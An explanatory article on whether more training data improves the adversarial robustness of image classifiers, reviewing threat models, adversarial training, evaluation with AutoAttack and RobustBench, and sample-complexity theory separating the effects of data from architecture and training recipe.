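# Does more training data improve adversarial robustness, and how can its effect be separated from that of architecture?

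## What adversarial robustness is and how data enter training

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when an attacker makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. An ordinary classifier can label nearly all the pictures in a test set correctly, then mislabel every one after an attacker alters the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice. One proposed explanation is a shortage of training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a dataset large enough to make a model accurate may be far too small to make it robust.

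Comparing a model trained on more data with one trained on less usually doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the two differ in other ways as well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists a 2024 model that correctly classifies 73.71% of the test images in a standard dataset under attack, and a 2023 model that correctly classifies 70.69%. The newer model was trained on 300 million computer-generated images and the older one on 50 million. But the newer model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), is also a larger network, with 94 layers rather than 70, and its training images came from a better generator. The leaderboard doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed to the three-point difference.

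### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker may make, determines what counts as slight. The following definition uses lightly simplified notation from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). For an image x that the classifier f correctly assigns to class y, x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights.

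Researchers mostly use two measures of distance, one of which is the ℓ∞ norm. A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, each from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, which is why ε is often written as a fraction of 255. Under the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, no number may change by more than 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All the numbers may change at once, and an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

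The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, commonly to 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker could shift one number by half its range or every number by a little over 2 steps. The two limits are not interchangeable, because moving every number by the full 8 steps gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit.

Researchers choose ε so that the true label should survive any allowed change (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). This holds only approximately. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had defeated their best model. They judged 727 to be invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable or the picture now seemed to show something else, so a score of 100% at ε = 8/255 is probably not a sensible target.

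### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Since "no change" is one of the allowed changes, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. It can be much lower. The ordinary network that RobustBench keeps for reference has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that the model's answer stays correct under every allowed change.

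Robust models usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, and the size of this gap, like the effect of data, is hard to separate from differences in architecture. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that 98 robust models trailed the best ordinary model on the same dataset by an average of 12.0 points of clean accuracy. The average gap was 7.6 points when they were compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, so more than a third of the apparent loss came from comparing different architectures. The 7.6-point figure is still rough, because Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for over half of the 186 models in the full benchmark.

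### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, looks for weights that make the loss small after an attacker has done their worst:

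$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, (x, y) for an image and its label drawn from the data distribution D, δ for the attacker's change to the image, and L for the loss. The inner maximization represents the attack, and the outer minimization represents training.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point inside the allowed set and repeats one step:

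$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The attacker uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and the attacker moves every number by a fixed amount α. The projection Π then returns any number that has left the allowed set S to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a value began at 120 and has reached 127, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. If the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128.

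Each iteration of adversarial training attacks a new batch of images using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attacks must be recomputed each time because the network's weak spots change with its weights. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, an iteration with the usual ten PGD steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary training iteration. Every image added to adversarial training requires this extra compute.

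### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change, and no tester can try them all. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, testers attack each image and count those the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust at that image, but a failed one may mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the attack was too weak to find one. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

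A model's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, reported 57.4% robust accuracy for a classifier under a 20-step PGD attack. RobustBench lists the same model at 54.92% under a stronger set of attacks. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, cite a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts that reduced it to 52.9%, though on only a tenth of the test set. The spread among these figures is wider than the gap between the two leaderboard models above, so figures from papers that used different attacks should not be compared.

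Croce and Hein traced the failures of plain PGD mainly to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. A fixed step size can leave the attack well short of the maximum loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions, so a model may appear robust merely because of the scale of its outputs.

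Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's prediction. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. None needs tuning by hand, so different laboratories can run the same test. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard, and it is still the common test.

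AutoAttack's figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. An attack adapted to MeanSparse, a RobustBench entry, cut its score from 75.28% to 73.10%, dropping it below the 73.71% model. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that testing at one ε gives only one point on a model's robustness curve, and that the curves of different models cross. When they varied ε, all ten of the ImageNet models they ranked under the ℓ∞ norm moved by at least two places. A gain from data at ε = 8/255 may therefore differ in size, or disappear, at another ε.

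A certificate proves that a network is robust on a given image, but proof methods can fail on images that are in fact safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. For one small network, RobustBench lists both 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, and the true value lies between them. This small gap comes with a low clean accuracy of 44.73%. For most networks the two bounds are much further apart, particularly when the training did not involve certification. Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, can provide certificates for larger networks.

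### The datasets

Four datasets recur throughout this literature. CIFAR-10, the source of the CIFAR figures above, contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Its large additional training set makes it convenient for experiments on data quantity; the counts below come from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers*. ImageNet-1k contains larger photographs of objects and animals, and its classes come from a bigger collection, ImageNet-21k.

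| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | 10 | 73,257, plus 531,131 extra | 26,032 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 (the validation set) |
| ImageNet-21k | about 21,000 | about 14 million | no standard test set |

The usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet-1k, so robust accuracies on the two are not comparable either.

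### Four ways of adding data

The simplest way to add training data is to collect more labelled examples for the same task, such as more photographs of the same ten classes. The theory addresses this case. More examples are expected to help because there is a large gap between training and test performance. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the whole training set even under attack. On new images, it reached about 87% clean accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy.

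Labels are expensive, so a second approach adds unlabelled or generated images to adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to guess labels for 500,000 similar pictures from the web, and then trained a new network adversarially on both sets. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports that unlabelled images bring over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones would. More recent work replaces web pictures with the output of a generative model, usually a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, so filtering its table for models without extra data still returns a model trained with 300 million generated images.

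In standard pretraining, the network first learns to classify images from a different dataset, such as ImageNet, without any attacks, and then trains adversarially on the task of interest. Adversarial pretraining attacks the images in both stages. Hendrycks and colleagues tried both methods on a version of ImageNet-1k shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.6 points over adversarial training from scratch, but they found no substantial robustness with standard pretraining.

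Writers often use "pretraining data" loosely for all four, so there is no single answer to whether more of it helps. The effect depends heavily on whether the network is trained on adversarially perturbed versions of the added images. When Carmon and colleagues repeated their procedure with the same 500,000 images but no adversarial training, clean accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy was 0%, compared with 62.5% robust accuracy for the adversarially trained version.

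### Architecture and training recipe

"Architecture" here covers the type of network, its size, its activation functions (the non-linear operations between layers) and its other components. The two main types are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and vision transformers, which cut it into patches and learn how the patches relate. Most CIFAR-10 models are Wide ResNets, a convolutional family whose names give depth and width. WideResNet-70-16, for example, has 70 layers, each 16 times the basic width, and 267 million weights. Size has been a rival to data as an explanation for robustness from the start. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unmodified images. They reasoned that the boundary between classes needs a more complicated shape to stay clear of a whole ball around each example.

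The training recipe is a third factor, alongside data and architecture. It includes the loss, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the length of training and when to stop, which matters because long adversarial training can lower robust accuracy on new images. The recipe's effect can be larger than the differences people attribute to data. RobustBench lists two versions of WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra data. The version trained with the original recipe of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. The version from the 2019 paper that introduced the TRADES loss scores 53.08%, though it was trained with a very slightly smaller ε.

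The effects of training recipe and architecture are also hard to separate. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, above the Wide ResNets on the leaderboard. But they had also changed the optimiser and trained their best model for five times as long as the previous leader. Longer training accounts for some of the gain. When they tripled the training of a smaller transformer on the same 50 million generated images, its robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.52%. The optimiser mattered more for one architecture than the other. A Wide ResNet did about equally well with either optimiser, but the transformer's clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 75.06% with the old one at the settings they tried. Training both networks with the old optimiser would therefore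 have handicapped the transformer, so anyone who wants a fair comparison of architectures has to decide whether to hold the recipe fixed or tune it separately for each.

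## Theory on how many examples robust learning needs

A trained network's robustness depends on its data, architecture and training recipe. Theorists can isolate the effect of data by choosing a simple data distribution and asking how many examples even the best possible learner would need, which is called the sample complexity of the task. If robust classification has a higher sample complexity than ordinary classification, then on that distribution no architecture or training recipe can make up for having too few examples.

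### The Gaussian model

The main example in Schmidt and colleagues has two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each example x is a list of d numbers equal to yθ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The vector θ is the class mean (not the network's weights, as in the previous section). It has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The learner is trained on n labelled examples, then tested on new ones, either unchanged or after an attacker has moved every coordinate by up to ε.

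A single example is enough for ordinary classification, provided σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). The learner multiplies the example x by its label y to get a weight vector w = yx, and classifies a new input x′ by the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x′⟩. With high probability, this classifier's error is at most 1%. One example contains very little information about any single coordinate of θ, but the inner product sums over all d coordinates, so most of the noise cancels.

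Robust classification takes more. The natural learner averages yx over all n examples, and its robust error falls to 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved a converse that covers every learner. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4) and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d). A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of ½, so with that few examples learning achieves almost nothing. Together the two results confine the number of examples to a narrow band:

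$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}}\;\le\;c'$$

Here c and c′ are constants. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows roughly as √d, while ordinary learning still needs only one. The limit comes from the information in the data, so more computing power or a more flexible model cannot remove it.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, closed the remaining log d gap by deriving the lowest robust error any learner can reach for each sample size n. They also proved that linear classifiers are optimal for two Gaussian classes of this kind, so a richer architecture would not help here.

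*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that linear classifiers can need more examples for robustness even when the classes are well separated, so the overlap between Gaussian classes isn't the only reason for the extra requirement. According to the same paper, *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) extends the Gaussian bounds to any norm, with matching upper and lower limits.

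### Why no learner can do better

The proof of the lower bound treats θ as random, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution, so that nobody can build the answer into the learner. Let z̄ be the average of yx over the n training examples. By Bayes' rule, the learner's knowledge of θ after seeing them is a normal distribution centred on

$$\mu=\frac{n}{\sigma^{2}+n}\,\bar z$$

Given the training data, a new positive example follows a normal distribution centred on μ, and a new negative example follows a normal distribution with the same covariance centred on −μ.

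If no coordinate of μ is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract μ from every positive example and add μ to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so an attacked input carries no information about its label. Any classifier's error on positive examples is the probability that it labels an attacked input negative, and its error on negative examples is the probability that it labels one positive. These two probabilities add up to 1, so the average error is one half.

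The last step is to find how large the number of examples n can be while μ stays this small. Each coordinate of μ is normal with mean zero and variance n/(σ² + n). The largest of d standard normal values exceeds √(8 log d) with probability at most 1/d. So the attack works with probability at least 1 − 1/d whenever n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d). Setting σ proportional to d^(1/4) gives the bound above.

The attacker in this proof uses one fixed shift for each class and doesn't need to know which classifier the learner chose. Schmidt and colleagues point out that this matches a known property of neural networks, where a change that fools one network often fools another.

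### A worked example

Take d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, let every coordinate of θ equal 1, and let w be the average of yx over the training examples. For a new example, the score y⟨w, x⟩ is normal with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. The classifier is right when the score is positive. The attacker's best move is to shift each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This gives a closed form, which Carmon and colleagues also derive:

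$$\text{robust error}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1-\langle w,\theta\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean error.

With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 5. The inner product ⟨w, θ⟩ is about 10,000 and ‖w‖₂ is about 510, so the clean error is Φ(−3.92), or about 0.004%. But ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700, because it sums absolute values and the noise therefore doesn't cancel. The attack lowers the score by about 20,300, roughly twice the average score, so the robust error is Φ(4.06), above 99.99%. About 42% of the weights have the wrong sign, which does little harm on unmodified inputs, but the attacker can exploit every weight, whatever its sign.

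More examples reduce the noise in the weights. With four examples, ‖w‖₁ falls to about 21,500, and the attack lowers the score by 10,760, slightly more than the average score. The robust error is about 71%, give or take six points depending on the examples drawn. With 16 examples, the attack lowers the score by about 6,500, and almost every input is still classified correctly.

| Training examples | Clean error, averaging | Robust error, averaging | Lowest robust error for any learner |
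|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 2 | under 0.0001% | 99.4% | 23% |
| 4 | under 0.0001% | 71% | 3% |
| 8 | under 0.0001% | 3.4% | 0.01% |
| 16 | under 0.0001% | 0.0006% | under 0.0001% |

The last column uses the optimal classifier of Bhagoji and colleagues with the same d, σ and ε, and with θ drawn at random as in the lower-bound proof. Averaging does almost equally badly on a random θ, so the columns are comparable. With these numbers, the simpler bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers only n below 0.085, which is less than one example, so it sets no useful limit here.

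One example is too few for any learner, since none averages less than 43% robust error. With four examples, averaging fails on 71% of attacked inputs, while the best learner would fail on 3%, so most of averaging's error at n = 4 comes from the learning rule rather than a shortage of data. The best learner shrinks each estimated coordinate of θ by ε and ignores any coordinate smaller than ε, because the attacker could erase it.

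### The Bernoulli model, where the model class matters

In the second distribution that Schmidt and colleagues study, every coordinate of θ and of x is either +1 or −1. Coordinate i of x equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate matches yθᵢ 60% of the time. As in the Gaussian model, one example is enough for a very good ordinary classifier, since setting w = yx gives a clean error of about 0.002%.

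A small attack makes that classifier misclassify nearly every input. Its average score on a new example is 400, with a standard deviation of about 98, and an attacker with ε = 0.1 can lower the score by 1,000. More data would help, because the weights would approach θ and the average score would rise to 2,000. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any method of learning a linear classifier needs on the order of ε²d / log d examples to do much better than chance. When ε is comparable to τ, and τ is proportional to d^(−1/4), this is again about √d, ignoring the logarithmic factor. Once ε exceeds 3τ, which is 0.3 here, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data is used to train it.

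Adding one non-linear step before classification removes the problem. The step replaces each coordinate with +1 if it is zero or above and with −1 otherwise. An attacker with ε below 1 can't push a coordinate from +1 or −1 past zero, so the step restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then keeps its 0.002% error under any such attack.

On this distribution, therefore, the number of examples needed depends on the model class. Linear classifiers need about √d examples, but linear classifiers with a thresholding step in front need only one. Starting with a linear classifier and one example, an experimenter who added examples would conclude that data had been the bottleneck, while one who added the threshold would conclude that the architecture had been, and both would have measured correctly. Because the effect of data depends on the architecture, which statisticians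 call an interaction, no single figure describes how much data contributes.

Thresholding works because the clean inputs take only two values, which are far apart. It wouldn't help in the Gaussian model, where linear classifiers are already optimal. Schmidt and colleagues found that it helped on nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10.

### Distributions that require exponentially many examples

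In the Gaussian model, the weight vector w = θ is very good at both tasks, and robustness only requires a more precise estimate of it. The requirement can be far larger when the robust classifier has to rely on different features from the ordinary one. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, built such a case and called the result "No Free Robustness". For any number of examples n, they constructed a family of two-class problems with three properties:

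- every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy;
- a simple learner reaches 100% clean accuracy with a linear classifier;
- every learner given n examples has a robust accuracy below 51%, on average over the family.

Each input has d − 1 large coordinates, which are +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny coordinate. A rule h assigns a label to every combination of the large coordinates. The tiny coordinate equals δ times that label, where δ is a small positive number. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the tiny coordinate's sign and ignore everything else. A robust classifier can't, because an attacker who may change the input by δ can set that coordinate to zero. The attacker can't flip the signs of the large coordinates, so anyone who knew h could apply it to those signs and always be right.

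The learner doesn't know h. The family contains one problem for every possible rule, so the learner can't infer the labels of some combinations from the labels of others. On a combination that didn't occur in training, any learner is right half the time. Since n examples cover at most n of the 2^(d−1) combinations, the average robust error is at least ½ − n/2^d. Prach and Lampert set d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7, which keeps the bound above 49%.

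For a training set of 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's, the recipe gives only 23 coordinates. The 22 large ones have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so average robust accuracy can't exceed 50.6%. Each additional coordinate doubles the number of examples needed.

They also proved that exponentially many examples are always enough under the ℓ∞ norm, provided the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is perfectly robust at ε = δ (where δ now stands for that classifier's margin). Inputs from different classes must then lie at least 2δ apart. With at least 37⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples, 99% of new inputs have a training example within distance δ, on average. For those inputs, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example gives the same answer after an attack of size δ/2, because the attacked input is still within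 1.5δ of that training example and at least 1.5δ from anything in another class. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and δ = 8/255, however, the number of examples given by the formula has more than 4,600 digits.

The lower bound relies on h having no pattern. If h were known in advance to copy one of the 22 large coordinates, a dozen examples instead of millions would almost always be enough to identify that coordinate and solve the same robust task. Architecture is one way to build in such assumptions.

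### Why unlabelled examples can be enough

Most of the extra examples in the Gaussian model don't need labels. Carmon and colleagues studied a slightly more general version, in which ordinary classification needs n₀ labelled examples and robust classification needs about n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀). They analysed self-training, the procedure behind their experiment with web images. The learner averages yx over n₀ labelled examples, uses the result to guess labels for a larger unlabelled set, then averages yx over that set using the guessed labels.

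The procedure tolerates wrong guesses because they shrink the signal without changing its direction, and the length of w doesn't affect a linear classifier's decisions. If a third of the guesses are wrong, two thirds of the examples contribute +θ and one third contribute −θ, which leaves θ/3 on average. Averaging also reduces the noise, by the square root of the number of examples, so a signal one third as strong requires about nine times as many examples, regardless of d.

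Carmon and colleagues proved that n₀ labelled examples and 288 n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled examples bring the expected robust error down to 0.1%, when ε²√(d/n₀) is large enough. Their bound for fully labelled data is the same except that the constant is 4 instead of 288. In the worked example above, the classifier trained on a single labelled example would label 16 new inputs with almost no mistakes, and averaging those 16 would cut the robust error from over 99.99% to 0.0006%.

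If only a fraction α of the unlabelled set comes from the two classes and the rest is pure noise, however, self-training needs 1/α² times as many unlabelled examples in total, because the irrelevant images add noise to the average without adding signal. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training cannot improve on this rate in the model. If one image in ten is relevant, the learner needs 100 times as many images, including ten times as many relevant ones. The number of added images may therefore be a poor measure of how much useful data a model received.

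Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, gave a more general reason why labels matter less for robustness. If a classifier f gets an attacked input x′ wrong, then either it already got the original x wrong or the attack changed its answer. Hence, for any distribution and any classifier,

$$\Pr\big[\exists x'\in B(x): f(x')\neq y\big]\;\le\;\Pr\big[\exists x'\in B(x): f(x')\neq f(x)\big]+\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

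where B(x) is the set of inputs the attacker can reach from x. The first term on the right measures stability, which means whether the answer stays the same under attack. It doesn't involve the true label, so a learner can reduce it using unlabelled examples. The second term is the ordinary error, and that does require labels.

The inequality holds for images as well as toy distributions. Its stability term is an average over the whole distribution, and the theorem does not specify how many unlabelled examples a learner needs to make that average small. Stability alone also doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable.

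For the Gaussian model, Zhai and colleagues showed that one labelled example and on the order of d unlabelled examples are enough to bring the robust error down to 1% for ε up to ½. Their learner finds the direction in which the unlabelled examples vary most, which is close to the direction of θ or −θ, then uses the labelled example to choose between the two. Self-training needs only about √d unlabelled examples, so even in this model the amount of data needed depends on the learning method. Experiments on real images by Uesato and colleagues agree with the theory that the inputs matter more than the labels.

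### What the proofs imply for images

A lower bound on a toy distribution proves that a classifier can be accurate but fragile simply because its training set is too small, even if the architecture and training method have no flaws. Since the Gaussian model is so simple, Schmidt and colleagues argue that any richer family of problems that can imitate it must be at least as hard. Prach and Lampert add that an accurate and robust image classifier must exist, because people can classify images accurately and robustly. That rules out one rival explanation, that the task is impossible, but it doesn't show that networks lack robustness because they have too little data.

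The lower bounds for "any learner" in these theorems are also limited because they average over every possible θ, or every possible rule h. They therefore apply to learners with no prior knowledge of which one is correct. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm could do well on the values of θ that correspond to real images while failing on most others. They note that convolution and pooling, two standard components of image networks, already build in some prior knowledge, and they suggest that adding more could help. The theorems are therefore compatible with a large role for architecture. Schmidt and colleagues also allow that real images may be less noisy than the model assumes.

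These results also don't predict how much data robust learning needs on a real dataset. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and √d is only about 55, so the Gaussian model suggests a moderate increase, while the "No Free Robustness" construction makes the requirement astronomically large at the same dimension. The Bernoulli model with a threshold requires no increase. Which of these models CIFAR-10 most resembles depends on how its classes are arranged in pixel space, which only experiments can determine.

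## Theory on when more data does not help

Robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, but more data doesn't necessarily improve every measure of performance. In some simple models, adversarial training on more data makes a classifier perform worse on unmodified inputs. In other theoretical results, the benefit of more data depends on the size of the network or on whether training includes attacks.

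### The clean gap between robust and ordinary models

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares two linear classifiers learned from the same n examples, one by ordinary training and one by adversarial training. Its results concern how much worse the adversarially trained classifier does on unmodified test inputs, not how well it does under attack.

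They used the Gaussian and Bernoulli models and restricted each weight to a fixed range, here −1 to 1. Their linear loss is minus the score y⟨w, x⟩, so it rewards large correct scores and doesn't count mistakes. Let u be the average of yx over the training examples. Ordinary training sets each weight to +1 or −1, matching the sign of u in that coordinate. Adversarial training should do the same, except that it should set the weight to zero wherever u is smaller than ε in absolute value, like the best robust learner in the previous section.

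The table below gives the average score on unmodified inputs when these rules are applied to a single coordinate with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. The best possible score is 1. The robust learner's average score is μ[Φ(√n(μ − ε)/σ) − Φ(−√n(μ + ε)/σ)].

| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | Adversarial, ε = 0.9 | Adversarial, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
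| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

At ε = 0.9, the gap between robust and ordinary training grows from 0.03 with one example to more than 0.37 with 16, then shrinks to 0.16 with 400. The robust classifier improves the whole time, so the gap widens only because the ordinary one improves faster.

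Chen and colleagues proved that this happens whenever ε is below μ. The gap widens until the number of examples is of order (σ/μ)² log(1/(1 − ε/μ)), which grows without limit as ε approaches μ. If ε is larger than μ, the gap never stops widening. The Bernoulli model behaves the same way, except that the gap oscillates around its trend.

The published proof makes a small error when a coordinate's average is smaller than ε. It assigns that coordinate a full-sized weight of the wrong sign, although a weight of zero has a lower training loss. The table uses the correct weight of zero, with which the gap is half as large but moves in the same direction.

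When the coordinates have different means, a robust learner with plenty of data uses only those whose mean exceeds ε. The other coordinates would still have helped on unmodified inputs, so more data cannot fully close the gap.

### When the robust model itself gets worse

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied the robust model's clean loss rather than the gap. They found that with a weak attacker, more data always lowers this loss. With a medium attacker, whose ε is slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again as data is added. With a strong attacker, whose ε is above μ, the loss rises once the training set passes a certain size.

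The strong case appears in the last column of the table, where the clean score drops from 0.30 to zero. The evidence for the medium case is a simulation rather than a theorem, because the proof relies on the same faulty weights. With the correct weights, the temporary rise disappears under the linear loss, as the steadily improving column for ε = 0.9 illustrates. But Min and colleagues also simulated a one-dimensional problem with μ = σ = 1 and a loss that counts mistakes, and saw a temporary rise for ε between 0.7 and 1.0.

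Robust accuracy need not fall with the clean score. An attacker with ε above μ can make the two classes identical, as in the lower-bound proof for the Gaussian model, so no classifier can beat guessing. A weight of zero is then optimal for the adversarial training objective. At ε = 1.5, the learner's average score under attack rises from −0.46 with one example to −0.01 with 64, even as its clean score collapses.

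Min and colleagues also built a toy problem, the Manhattan model, in which the same thing happens to accuracy. The data lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a boundary in each column, which stays at height zero unless training moves it. Suppose ε is larger than 2μ. When a positive point appears in the training set, adversarial training lowers that column's boundary to μ − ε so that the attacker can't push the point across. This is below −μ, so the classifier now mislabels the column's negative point.

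Each newly seen column therefore adds a clean mistake, and clean error rises from zero towards 50% as the training set grows. Robust accuracy also rises from zero towards 50%, because the attacker could fool both points when the boundary was at zero but can fool only one after it moves. If ε is below 2μ, clean error is zero for any number of training examples.

CIFAR-10 as a whole is not in the strong regime at ε = 8/255, since published classifiers correctly classify more than 70% of its test images under attack. Individual features may still be weaker than the attack, and more data wouldn't recover the clean accuracy lost by ignoring them. Researchers who add data should therefore report clean and robust accuracy separately.

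### The law of robustness

These results hold the classifier's form fixed. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) asked how large a model has to be to fit its data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the model's output to the change in the input that caused it. If the output is 1 at some input and the Lipschitz constant is L, an attacker has to move the input by at least 1/L to bring the output to zero.

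Take n training points in d dimensions whose labels contain random noise of variance σ², and a model f with p parameters. If its mean squared error on the training points is at most σ² − η, for some positive η, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the sign ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. An error below σ² means that the model has fitted some of the noise.

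With 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, nd is 100,000. Ignoring η/σ and the factors omitted by ≳, a model with 1,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least √100 = 10. The bound falls to about 3.2 with 10,000 parameters and to 1 with 100,000. With ten times as many points, the bound for the largest model rises back to 3.2. Lowering it to 1 again takes a million parameters, so the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of points for a model to fit them equally smoothly.

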